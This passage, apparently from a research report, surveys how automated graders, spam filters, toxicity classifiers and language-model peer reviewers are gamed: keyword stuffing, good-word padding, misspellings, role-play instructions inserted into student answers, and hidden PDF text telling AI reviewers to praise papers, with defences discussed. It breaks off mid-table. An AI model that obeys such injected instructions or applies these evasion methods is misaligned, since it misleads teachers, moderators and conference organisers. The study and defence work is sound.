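Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, guessed from the correct answers that Edgenuity revealed afterwards that the program was searching for particular words. From then on Lazare wrote two long sentences followed by a jumble of words that seemed relevant, and he began to get full marks on every assignment. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes her example of a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location, for which he added words like "wealth", "caravan", "ship" and "India".

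The Independent reported that Edgenuity's help pages described marking rules that would let pupils raise their marks by adding likely keywords to an answer. On some questions, an answer with none of the listed keywords scored 0 percent and an answer with at least one scored 100. On others, the mark depended on how many keywords the answer contained. Suppose that a question has six keywords, each worth a sixth of the marks. A sensible answer that uses three of them gets 50 percent. If the pupil then adds twenty guesses that include the other three, the mark rises to 100. Wrong guesses don't lower the mark, because neither rule subtracts anything for irrelevant words. Some students pasted the question into the answer box and got full marks, presumably because the question contained a keyword.

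A model that learns from word counts can arrive at much the same rule as a fixed word list, because correct answers contain the listed words more often than wrong ones do. The fixed list itself is not a learned grader, since nobody fitted it to human marks.

The reports are based on accounts from a few students. Monica Chin of The Verge, whose article Low (2020) reproduces, spoke to eight. A developer familiar with the platform estimated that short answers made up less than 5 percent of its course content, and teachers could review the marks. It is not known how many pupils used the trick or how many teachers noticed.

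### Tests of short-answer scorers before chatbots

In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) argued that a testing organisation should measure how easily people can game a scoring engine before using it on real candidates. They demonstrated a method on three open-source engines from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a public competition to build scoring software. They simulated pupils who lengthen their answers, repeat words from the question or insert academic vocabulary.

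The procedure needs no cheating students. The researcher scores a set of genuine answers, changes each one as a cheating student might, and scores them again. If T(x) is the altered version of answer x, the engine's susceptibility to that strategy is the average of

score(T(x)) − score(x).

None of the three alterations adds knowledge, so on average they should not raise the scores a sound engine gives. ETS, where both researchers worked, patented this kind of test, which Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) describe in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*.

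In *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) generated fake answers for standard short-answer datasets, ranging from random characters to text written by a language model. A state-of-the-art scorer accepted up to 60 percent of the answers made by shuffling the words of real ones. Training the scorers on examples of fake answers helped considerably but did not solve the problem.

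The 60 percent figure is alarming as a measure of how well the scorers understand answers, but less alarming as a measure of how easily students can cheat. A student who can supply all the words of a correct answer probably knows the answer and gains nothing by scrambling them. Lists of likely keywords are a more practical threat because a student can compile one from the textbook without understanding it. Ding and colleagues found that such lists could earn good grades, so the Edgenuity trick also works on scorers trained on human marks.

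A human reader would spot a scrambled answer or a word list at once. In *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2022), Filighera and three colleagues looked for changes that a teacher might miss. They inserted adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers where such words would naturally go, and kept those that led the grader to accept the answer. The attack, which needed only the grader's verdicts, reduced the accuracy of graders built on BERT and T5, two Google language models, by 10 to 22 percentage points. People found the altered answers less natural but were not significantly more likely to suspect cheating.

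Adding an adverb to a wrong answer about electric circuits does not make it right, so gaining marks this way is clearly exploitation. Finding words that work takes many attempts, and a pupil in an examination gets only one. The method becomes practical if the same words work on many questions, because one student could then find them and share them with others.

Essay scorers of the same period had a related fault. Kabra, Li and colleagues (2020) mixed unrelated content into essays and found that changing as much as a quarter of the text did not lower the scores. On average, the unrelated content raised them.

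### Attacks on language models that grade answers

Large language models handle word order and paraphrase far better than these scorers, but a student can also try to cheat by giving the models instructions. In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often two kinds of added text changed a model's verdict on an answer.

The researchers tested seven open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, all small by 2026 standards. Each model received a question, its solution and a student's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Four of the five datasets contained mathematics problems without student answers, so the researchers had 42 language models write the answers. The fifth, SciEntsBank, contains real students' answers to science questions.

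One attack added a plain instruction, framed as a role-playing game, to treat the answer as correct. The other added a string of 20 tokens (words or word fragments), which an algorithm had refined over as many as 500 rounds using the grading model's internal gradients. Averaging the published success rates over the five datasets gives:

| Grading model | Optimised string | Role-play instruction |
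|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (no instruction training) | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 6% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 29% | 40% |
| InternLM2.5-7B-Chat | 20% | 27% |

A model that is better at following its user's instructions can also be more likely to follow a student's, as the role-play attack on the Qwen models shows. The version without instruction training almost never followed the student's request, the instruction-trained version of the same size followed it two times in three, and the larger one did so nearly every time.

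The figures also overstate what a student could do, because the instruction worked best when it came after the whole grading prompt, where only the person who runs the grader can write. Li and colleagues compared positions on questions from China's college entrance examination. The instruction succeeded 49 percent of the time at the end of the prompt, 30 percent directly after the student's answer, where a student could put it, and 15 percent directly before the answer. A success rate of 30 percent is still far too high for an examination, but a teacher who read the answer would see the instruction.

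Li and colleagues also scored how well each attack avoids detection, with a measure called the camouflage attack score. It combines the success rate with the ratio, r, of the grader's accuracy after the attack to its accuracy before. When r is near 1, someone who checks only overall accuracy will not notice the attack. The optimised strings scored higher on average than the instructions. Oddly, an attack that destroys nearly all of the grader's accuracy gets a higher weight than one that halves it, because the formula weights r by a curve proportional to 1/√(r(1 − r)), which is lowest at r = 0.5 and rises towards 0 and 1.

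Attacks were even harder to detect when they made the grader mark some right answers wrong as well as wrong answers right, because the errors balanced out. This could suit a saboteur with access to a whole class's answers, but it wouldn't help a student who wants a better mark.

### Lenient marks and exploitable marks

"AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans" was the headline in Times Higher Education in August 2026. It might seem to describe the same problem, but a generous grader isn't necessarily easy to exploit. A simple formula separates the two. Suppose that a grader's mark is

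mark = a + b·q + c·s,

where q is the essay's true quality and s is a surface feature such as its length. A lenient grader has a high a, which lifts everyone equally and gives nobody a reason to write differently. If b is below 1, the grader squeezes good and bad essays together. Only c, the reward for the surface feature itself, gives a student something to exploit.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, using the same seven criteria as the university's markers. The human marks averaged 66.1 out of 100. With only the rubric and a separate chat for each essay, GPT-4o averaged 1.2 marks more than the humans, a difference that could be chance, and GPT-5.1 Instant averaged 3.6 fewer. When the researchers fed the essays one after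 another into a single chat, the two models averaged 7.1 and 7.3 marks more than the humans. When given human marks, or marks with feedback, as examples, both models averaged about 2 to 5 marks more than the humans.

The same model can mark harshly or leniently depending on how the user arranges the chats. Kay and colleagues suspect that the models give higher marks as they go, but did not test this. The newspaper's most striking figure, a 40-mark gap between ChatGPT and a human, was for the single criterion of organisation, and overall marks differed by at most 24.

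The compression was more consistent than the leniency. According to the researchers' statistical fit, the models would give about 66 to an essay that a human had marked at 50 and about 67 to one marked at 80, which would make b almost zero. Part of this compression must be an artefact, because only one person marked each essay and the researchers chose the sample to cover a wide range of those marks. Some of the lowest-marked essays will have had a harsh marker and some of the highest-marked a lenient one, so a second human would probably also have given them marks closer to the middle. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that an agreed mark from several people would be a better standard.

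OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, comes from a project led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi. The team collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three British universities had submitted for real assessments. They tried 27 prompt designs each on Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, kept the best, and had all three models mark every essay. The combined AI mark fell in the same degree class as the official one for 63 percent of the essays from Cambridge, 53 percent from Nottingham and 35 percent from Manchester Metropolitan.

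The researchers also found that the AI marks rose with essay length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and the use of words that connect ideas. Vocabulary had a small to medium effect on the combined mark, and the other features had small effects. The human marks on the same essays had almost no relation to any of these features. Talmi told the University of Cambridge (2026) that heavy reliance on such models would favour "linguistic style over the substance of sound academic judgement".

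This is suggestive but does not measure c, because nobody lengthened an essay or swapped in rarer words to see whether the mark changed. Human marks also contain more random error than those of a model that gives almost the same mark each time, and random error weakens correlations. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether verbosity influences models that compare short answers with a reference.

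When a grader compresses marks, even a small bonus for a surface feature can offset a larger gap in substance. Suppose richer vocabulary earns 2 extra marks. That makes up for an essay that is 2 marks worse in substance if the grader counts the difference in full, but 4 marks worse if the grader halves it. All three of OpRaise's models compressed the marks despite prompts designed to prevent it, so combining their marks did not remove the compression.

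### AI judges in school writing assessments

No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, is more optimistic about automated marking. Its judges pick the better of two pieces of writing instead of giving marks, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. The company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that it first asked language models for marks, but they sometimes made "big and inexplicable errors". The models did much better at comparisons, and now make about 90 percent of them.

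After a year of this, the company's director of education, Daisy Christodoulou, and its chief executive, Chris Wheadon, wrote *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), which sets out the evidence on what the AI judges reward. The AI judges agree with human judges on 82 to 83 percent of comparisons, while two humans agree with each other on about 85 percent. Scores rise as children get older and correlate well from one session to the next. In an assessment of Australian pupils in years 2 to 6, scores rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research had found. Christodoulou reads the largest disagreements after every assessment and finds that most come from people who pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting.

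She has also tried to imagine how a pupil might get an undeserved top mark, and writes that she "can't really find any method that would work". Her observation is useful because she reads a great many scripts, but the authors list adversarial tests as future work, and their other evidence can't rule out that the AI relies on a surface feature. They point out that an AI could in principle be measuring essay length, with perfectly reproducible results. Older children generally write more, so scores based only on word count would also rise with age.

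Human judges make the remaining 10 percent of comparisons, so two people look at every script. When a reader asked about pupils who might write instructions to the AI, No More Marking answered that those two people could flag the problem, and that schools could warn pupils that people would see their work. That should deal with blatant tricks, but padding is harder to correct because two human choices out of roughly twenty can't move a script's score very far. If the AI judges consistently preferred longer scripts and the human judges did not, though, the pattern would be visible across thousands of human decisions, even if not in any single script.

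### Where software decides marks, and who tries to game it

Rules on human involvement vary widely. In England, exam boards may not leave a student's mark to AI alone, as the regulator Ofqual confirms in *Principles of AI use in marking* (January 2026). Schools have more freedom with practice papers. Hedlund's *Bias Bytes Special Edition* discusses a BBC report on a Yorkshire school that uses AI alongside human markers for mock exams.

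Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers on its state tests, known as STAAR, in the 2023–24 school year. The Texas Education Agency planned for people to rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those that the engine scored with low confidence or that were unlike the answers it was trained on. This check catches gibberish and answers in another language. It is weaker than having people read every answer, because an answer that successfully exploits the engine may well look normal and get a confident score.

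At universities, the individual lecturer often decides whether a person reads an essay after AI grades it. Copeland (2026) notes in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that the makers of learning platforms now advertise built-in AI grading, which a lecturer can start with one click.

The public record of students gaming these systems is small compared with the laboratory results. It consists of the Edgenuity reports and the memorised templates that testing companies look for in English examinations. Li and colleagues cite surveys in which 70 to 86 percent of students admitted to cheating at some point in college, but those surveys predate language models and concern cheating in general. Students have a motive to exploit automated graders, but few seem to have done so. One reason may be that a student willing to cheat on coursework can have a chatbot write the whole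 answer, which takes less effort than working out a grader's weaknesses. The record probably understates the problem, because successful exploitation would leave little trace.

Graders are also easier to exploit when students get quick feedback and can try again. Edgenuity gave Lazare Simmons a mark within a second, showed him the correct answers and then set him another question of the same type, so he and his mother could work out the rule in a few attempts. Students get a similar chance when AI instantly marks their homework and practice essays, though not in annual state tests. If they can resubmit a draft until the mark goes up, they don't need to understand why it changed.

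## Toxicity classifiers and spam filters

A spam filter estimates how likely an email is to be unwanted, and a toxicity classifier estimates how likely a comment is to be abusive. Both are learned graders because developers train them on messages that people have labelled. Spammers and abusive commenters want a low score, unlike students using an automated grader, so they benefit from the surface features of harmless text, such as everyday vocabulary and an absence of known insults.

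### Good words in spam

Naive Bayes, the most popular kind of spam filter in the early 2000s, adds up evidence word by word. During training, it counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It then scores a new message as

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word contributes a positive number if it is more common in spam and a negative number if it is more common in legitimate mail. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail. This assumption is false, but it lets the filter add the contributions.

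Take an invented example in which spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is 0, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 0. An advertisement contains suspicious words that total +6, which means odds of about 400 to 1 that it is spam. The spammer adds eight innocent words, each a little over twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam and therefore worth −0.8. The total becomes

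6 + 8 × (−0.8) = −0.4,

and the message gets through. The filter's estimate of the probability of spam has dropped from 99.8 percent to 40 percent, although the advertisement itself is unchanged. As with the nonsense essays that e-rater over-scored, a sum lets a surplus of one feature make up for a fault elsewhere.

Spammers were already using such "good word" attacks when Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words they needed. The researchers trained two filters on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. They set each filter to block 10 percent of legitimate mail by mistake, a high figure that partly reflects labelling errors. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

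| How the spammer chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Short search with test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Long search with test messages | 29 | 9 |

The first two rows give the result for the most effective word list against each filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already padded so many emails with them. The short search took 3,000 to 4,300 test messages and the long one took more than 60,000, which might be worthwhile for a spammer who sends millions of emails.

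The maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. It gave a few words very large weights, which helped with ordinary mail but also gave spammers more to gain from finding those words. The word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate mail alone supplied 63 percent of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13 percent for naive Bayes.

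### Altered spelling and friendly words in abusive comments

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched a free toxicity classifier called Perspective in February 2017. Its developers had collected millions of comments and asked panels of ten people to rate each one. That same month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Perspective on nine insulting sentences from its demonstration site (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They altered the spelling of the insults by hand and kept the sentences easy to read. The original sentences scored 79 to 91 percent for toxicity, and the altered ones scored 2 to 20 percent.

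Hosseini and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding "not" so that each sentence denied the insult. The scores fell only slightly, to between 65 and 84 percent. Perspective was evidently responding to particular words much more than to the sentence's meaning. Nine sentences are too few to establish how often an altered insult would evade the classifier, though, and the researchers found that it coped fairly well with random misspellings.

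Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran a more systematic test on seven hate speech classifiers from earlier research. Two used short sequences of characters as features, and five used words. The researchers automatically altered the hateful texts in each test set by misspelling words, changing the boundaries between words or appending 10 to 50 unrelated words. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of hate speech that a model catches with the share of the texts it flags that are hateful. F1 ranges from 0 for a model that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect model.

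| Classifier and training data | Unaltered | Misspelled | Boundaries changed | Common words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia | .75 | .60 | .54 | .48 |
| Neural network on characters, Wikipedia | .75 | .55 | .56 | .50 |
| Logistic regression on words, tweets sorted into three classes | .50 | .30 | .01 | .48 |
| CNN+GRU network on words, the same tweets in two classes | .43 | .31 | .00 | .04 |
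| CNN+GRU network on words, racist and sexist tweets | .76 | .27 | .00 | .64 |
| CNN+GRU network on words, tweets about refugees and Muslims | .69 | .23 | .00 | .18 |
| LSTM network on words, racist and sexist tweets | .70 | .40 | .00 | .27 |

CNN+GRU and LSTM are neural networks that process a text's words in order. The more effective of two attacks that change word boundaries broke every word-based model, while no attack completely broke the character models. The data may explain part of this difference, because the character models graded Wikipedia comments, which are about four times as long as the tweets. The difference is also structural, because changing word boundaries leaves no words that a word-based model can match, but keeps most short character sequences intact.

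Adding words barely affected one word-based model. Its training data separated hateful, merely offensive and ordinary tweets, and most of the non-hateful tweets were offensive. Everyday words are not typical of offensive tweets, so adding them did little to move a hateful tweet into the offensive class.

The attack in the paper's title changed word boundaries and added a single friendly word, "love". It reduced the word-based models to an F1 of .01 or less. Gröndahl and colleagues also tried it on Perspective with Hosseini's nine sentences, and every score fell from at least .88 to .37 or lower. Perspective labelled anything below .40 as unlikely to be toxic. Hosseini's own altered versions of the sentences, which had scored between .02 and .20 in 2017, this time scored between .38 and .94. Google had apparently improved the classifier's handling of misspellings, but the "love" attack still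 got past it.

Misspelling and padding exploit separate weaknesses. Suppose the +6 in the spam example comes from three suspicious words that score +2 each. If the spammer misspells all three, a filter with a fixed vocabulary has no counts for the new spellings, so each scores 0 and their total falls to 0. Padding leaves the +6 in place but outweighs it with added words that total −6.4. Correcting the spelling would restore the +6 but wouldn't counter the padding.

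Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the second weakness to a mismatch between how classifiers work and what makes a comment hateful. A classifier weighs all the material in a text, so its output depends on which kind predominates. But whether a comment is hateful depends only on whether it contains hateful material, so an insult makes a comment abusive no matter how much polite text surrounds it.

### False alarms from identity terms and dialect

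Classifiers that rely on individual words also give high toxicity scores to text that isn't abusive. Gröndahl and colleagues found that adding a common swear word to "You are great" raised its Perspective score from .03 to .82. Jigsaw's own researchers reported in 2018 that early versions of the classifier also gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traces the second error to the training data. Most of the training comments that mentioned terms for race, religion or gender were toxic, and annotators had mostly labelled them correctly, so the classifier learned to treat the terms themselves as signs of toxicity. In a naive Bayes model, if 3 percent of toxic comments and 1 percent of harmless ones contain an identity term, the term adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds that a comment is toxic, wherever it appears. An abusive writer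 can look for ways to lower the score, but someone describing their own life has no reason to expect the term to raise it.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or examine the service. It reports that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, writing by and about LGBT people, and slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Perspective also flagged replies that argue against hate speech, and missed hatred expressed without the usual words. Researchers outside Jigsaw can measure these disparities but can't explain them, because the company has not documented who the annotators were or how they worked. The over-flagging of dialect could come from the annotators, their instructions or the selection of comments.

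The errors also affected language models, because Google and DeepMind have used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this removes a disproportionate amount of writing by the over-flagged groups, leaving models worse at understanding it. If developers then use Perspective to evaluate the finished models, they can't detect the loss, because the evaluation has the same errors.

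False alarms depend on a classifier's threshold as well as its scores. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine hate speech detectors, and all but one raised many false alarms on texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 of these texts as hateful and wrongly flagged 508. The researchers link the problem to the thresholds they chose, since it did not appear in the results of the study they were replicating. Lowering a threshold to catch disguised abuse also flags more people who merely use a word the detector associates with abuse.

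### Defences and what they cost

Grading text by its characters instead of its words helps against altered spelling, because a misspelled insult still shares most of its character sequences with the original. Jigsaw later rebuilt Perspective on this principle. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that takes in a comment's raw bytes and learns during training how to group them, instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary.

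The change did little harm to performance on ordinary text. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the new model scored .977 on English comments, against .982 for a model whose vocabulary Jigsaw had built specially for online comments. Its average score over twelve languages was much higher, at .910 against .840. Lees and colleagues report that it matched or beat strong alternatives on deliberately obscured text, though they describe work on such attacks as unfinished.

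Text normalisation restores standard spelling before the classifier grades a comment. In Gröndahl's tests, a spell-checker raised the LSTM network's F1 on misspelled texts from .40 to .67, close to its original .70. For the network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims, it raised F1 only from .23 to .43. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a spell-checker may also increase false alarms. Character models can also ignore spaces. This undid the changes to word boundaries and lowered F1 by at most .03.

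In adversarial training, developers add correctly labeled altered examples to the training data, a method they have since applied to models that check answers. It worked well against padding, raising the LSTM network's F1 from .27 to .68, and fairly well against misspelling. For word-based models, it also undid most of the damage from one way of changing word boundaries. It did almost nothing against a second, more effective way of changing them, which left each altered comment unlike anything in the training data. The same program generated the alterations for training and testing, so these gains apply to attacks the developers already know about.

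*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) compared adversarial training with a more targeted method for newer language models. This method finds and suppresses the attention heads (the components that pass information between words) that attacks exploit. It worked better than adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another. The same heads also helped to recognise real toxicity, so suppressing them lowered one model's accuracy on unaltered text by 1.7 percentage points when a tenth of the comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when nine tenths were.

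Neither spelling correction nor character-level grading helps with padding, but a filter can score parts of a message separately and block the whole if any part looks like spam. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, combine the parts' spam probabilities p1, p2 and so on as

P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn).

In the invented example, the advertisement scores +6 (a probability of 99.8 percent) and the padding scores −6.4 (0.2 percent). The formula gives 99.8 percent for the whole message, whereas adding the scores gave 40 percent.

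The difficulty is separating the advertisement from the padding. Jorgensen and colleagues tried several ways of dividing messages, including cutting them in half and sorting their words into suspicious, neutral and innocent groups. They then added up to 500 innocent words to half of the spam in a public collection of emails. The table shows how much spam each filter caught when 90 percent of the messages it blocked really were spam:

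| Filter | No words added | 500 words added to half of the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words sorted into three groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Naive Bayes did about as badly as if every padded message had got through. Sorting the words nearly eliminated the effect, but the filter did about two percentage points worse on unaltered spam. Every filter did worse against an imaginary spammer who knew its training data and features and added every useful innocent word to every message. The sorting filter caught 74 percent of this spam, while the three ordinary filters caught less than 6 percent. However, its false alarms rose so much that the researchers considered all the filters defeated.

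A seemingly simpler solution is to ignore innocent words altogether. When Jorgensen and colleagues tried this, padding had no effect, but the filters lost evidence that is useful when nobody is adding innocent words on purpose, and they never caught more than 76 percent of spam.

Scoring a text by its worst passage can also increase false alarms in long texts. If a harmless comment has twenty passages and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged is about 18 percent, assuming the errors are independent. A moderator who adopts this rule therefore needs a higher threshold for each passage, which lets some mild abuse through.

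Lowd and Meek found that frequently retraining the filter on recent spam was the only effective defence against good words. Their attacks cut the amount of spam the original filters blocked by 63 to almost 100 percent. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. However, the padding came from the same word lists each time, so the defence depends on developers retraining faster than spammers find new words.

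Retraining also gives spammers influence over the filter. As it learns from padded spam, it starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks more genuine mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests that showed this effect. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent in one and from 94 to 84 percent in the other. Blaine Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make a filter unusable.

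### Current moderation models and the end of Perspective

Newer moderation models are still easy to exploit. Becker and colleagues repeated attacks from an earlier study, HateBench, on the September 2024 version of OpenAI's current moderation model. The attacks succeeded about 5 percentage points less often than they had against its predecessor. Even the least effective attack succeeded on 67 percent of a new random sample of 120 hateful texts. In a small manual check, about 80 percent of the texts that got through were still as hateful as before, so roughly half of the sample evaded the model without becoming less hateful.

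Becker and colleagues also found that the original study somewhat overstated the danger. Six of its 120 test texts were below the detection threshold before anyone altered them, so they counted as successful attacks. Most of the attacks also needed more than a hundred queries per text. A platform can limit these queries by temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail, as Hosseini and colleagues suggested in 2017.

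Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. Hartmann and colleagues report that at its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, including comments for the New York Times. They have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study it, but after the shutdown nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to test it on newly altered comments.

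The alternatives have some of the same problems. Detoxify, a widely used open-source classifier, was trained on data released by Jigsaw, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its default version can change without users knowing, as Perspective did. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, both downloadable language models, let each user define abuse in a prompt, which makes results hard to compare across users.

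Many sites will probably switch to general-purpose language models. A reply to a user's question in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, recommended doing so. Such models can take more account of context than a word-based classifier, but a persistent writer can still get past them. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoHarmBench* that after twelve rounds of rewriting with feedback, an average of 80.3 percent of harmful Chinese texts got past seven leading models while remaining recognisably harmful.

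## Language models as peer reviewers

Language models also grade research papers, which are far longer than comments or exam answers. Large computer science conferences send each submission to several researchers, who review it and usually score it. Senior researchers called area chairs then recommend which papers to accept. Reviewers are in short supply. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026).

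### How conferences and reviewers use language models

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large official trial of AI peer review, at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The system checked each of 22,977 papers in stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The organisers labelled the reviews as AI-written, left out scores and placed each one alongside at least two human reviews. In a survey, 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. Only 14 percent of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Some respondents worried that authors would start tailoring their papers to the AI reviewer.

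Other conferences are still experimenting. At NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, volunteer reviewers work alone, with a language model they can use freely, or with one that comes with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows AI reviews only to authors and doesn't use those reviews in its decisions, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026).

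Many reviewers use language models on their own initiative. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that classified 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose such use and take responsibility for the output. ICML set two policies for 2026. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews but not for judging papers or drafting reviews. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5 percent of those under the looser policy admitted using one in a forbidden way. Even permitted polishing can change a review's content. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example in which a model asked only to improve the wording added technical points of its own.

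Kim and colleagues also assigned some reviewers and papers to the two policies at random. Average scores were almost the same, 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser policy. The result suggests that limited help from a model does not inflate scores, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who let a model judge the paper, because both policies forbade that.

To enforce the ban, ICML's organisers hid an instruction in every PDF telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to these reviewers. The method mostly catches people who paste in a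 model's output without editing it.

Some authors had already used the same trick for their own benefit. In 2025, readers found preprints with hidden text instructing AI reviewers to be positive. As with the instructions added to student answers, a model that complies is following the author's instructions rather than misjudging the writing. Most conferences forbid hidden instructions and reject papers that contain them. The design of a reviewing system may also help. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several systems on papers with inserted instructions, and one system's scores changed little, possibly because its final stage never received the inserted text. Neither the ban nor this design stops an author from rewording a paper to get a higher score from the model.

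### What a review score measures

A review score is meant to sum up whether a paper is correct, new and important. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language processing conferences, asks reviewers for an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, and for scores on soundness, excitement and reproducibility. Nobody can check the overall score against a paper's true quality, so researchers compare it with the scores of other reviewers, who often disagree. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.26 between human scores for the same paper in a sample of 984 ACL Rolling Review submissions. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2021, each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

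Language models tend to give papers high scores. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Two models, both old by 2026 standards, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group when they saw only the text. Baumann and colleagues tested newer models on 60 ICLR papers and found that AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. As with lenient marking of student essays, high scores alone do not make a reviewer exploitable. Shared preferences are a greater concern, because a rewrite that raises one model's score may raise the others' scores too.

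King and Worthington (2026) take a much more favourable view in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Even if the comments are better and help honest authors, dishonest authors could still find the scores easy to raise.

### Ten rounds of review and editing

Baumann and colleagues gave language models the 60 ICLR papers with an AI review of each, and asked them to rewrite the papers. A single rewrite cost about 25 cents per paper and raised the AI score by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model. They call this "paper laundering". Hatzel and colleagues object that the prompts did not strictly forbid changes of substance, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites added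 interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

Hatzel and colleagues designed *Review Arcade* as a stricter test. They first had six models review its 984 papers: Qwen3.6-35B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4. Qwen's scores correlated with human scores at 0.28 on average, about as well as human scores correlate with each other. This somewhat overstates Qwen's agreement with humans, because the calculation compared its score with the closest human score. The best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, hardly better than the 0.68 from giving every paper a 2.5.

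Qwen filled every role in the editing experiment. In each round it reviewed the paper, then acted as an editor, picking one criticism and proposing one change of a permitted type, such as clarifying a statement or reorganising a passage. A final check tested whether the type was on the list and whether the text to be replaced was in the paper. If the change failed, the paper stayed as it was for that round. The strictest version of the prompt forbade lies, changes of meaning and anything that would need new experiments. The final check did not test for changes of meaning, so that rule depended largely on the editor following the prompt.

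The table shows how scores had changed after ten rounds:

| What the editor could do | Score fell | No change | Score rose | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
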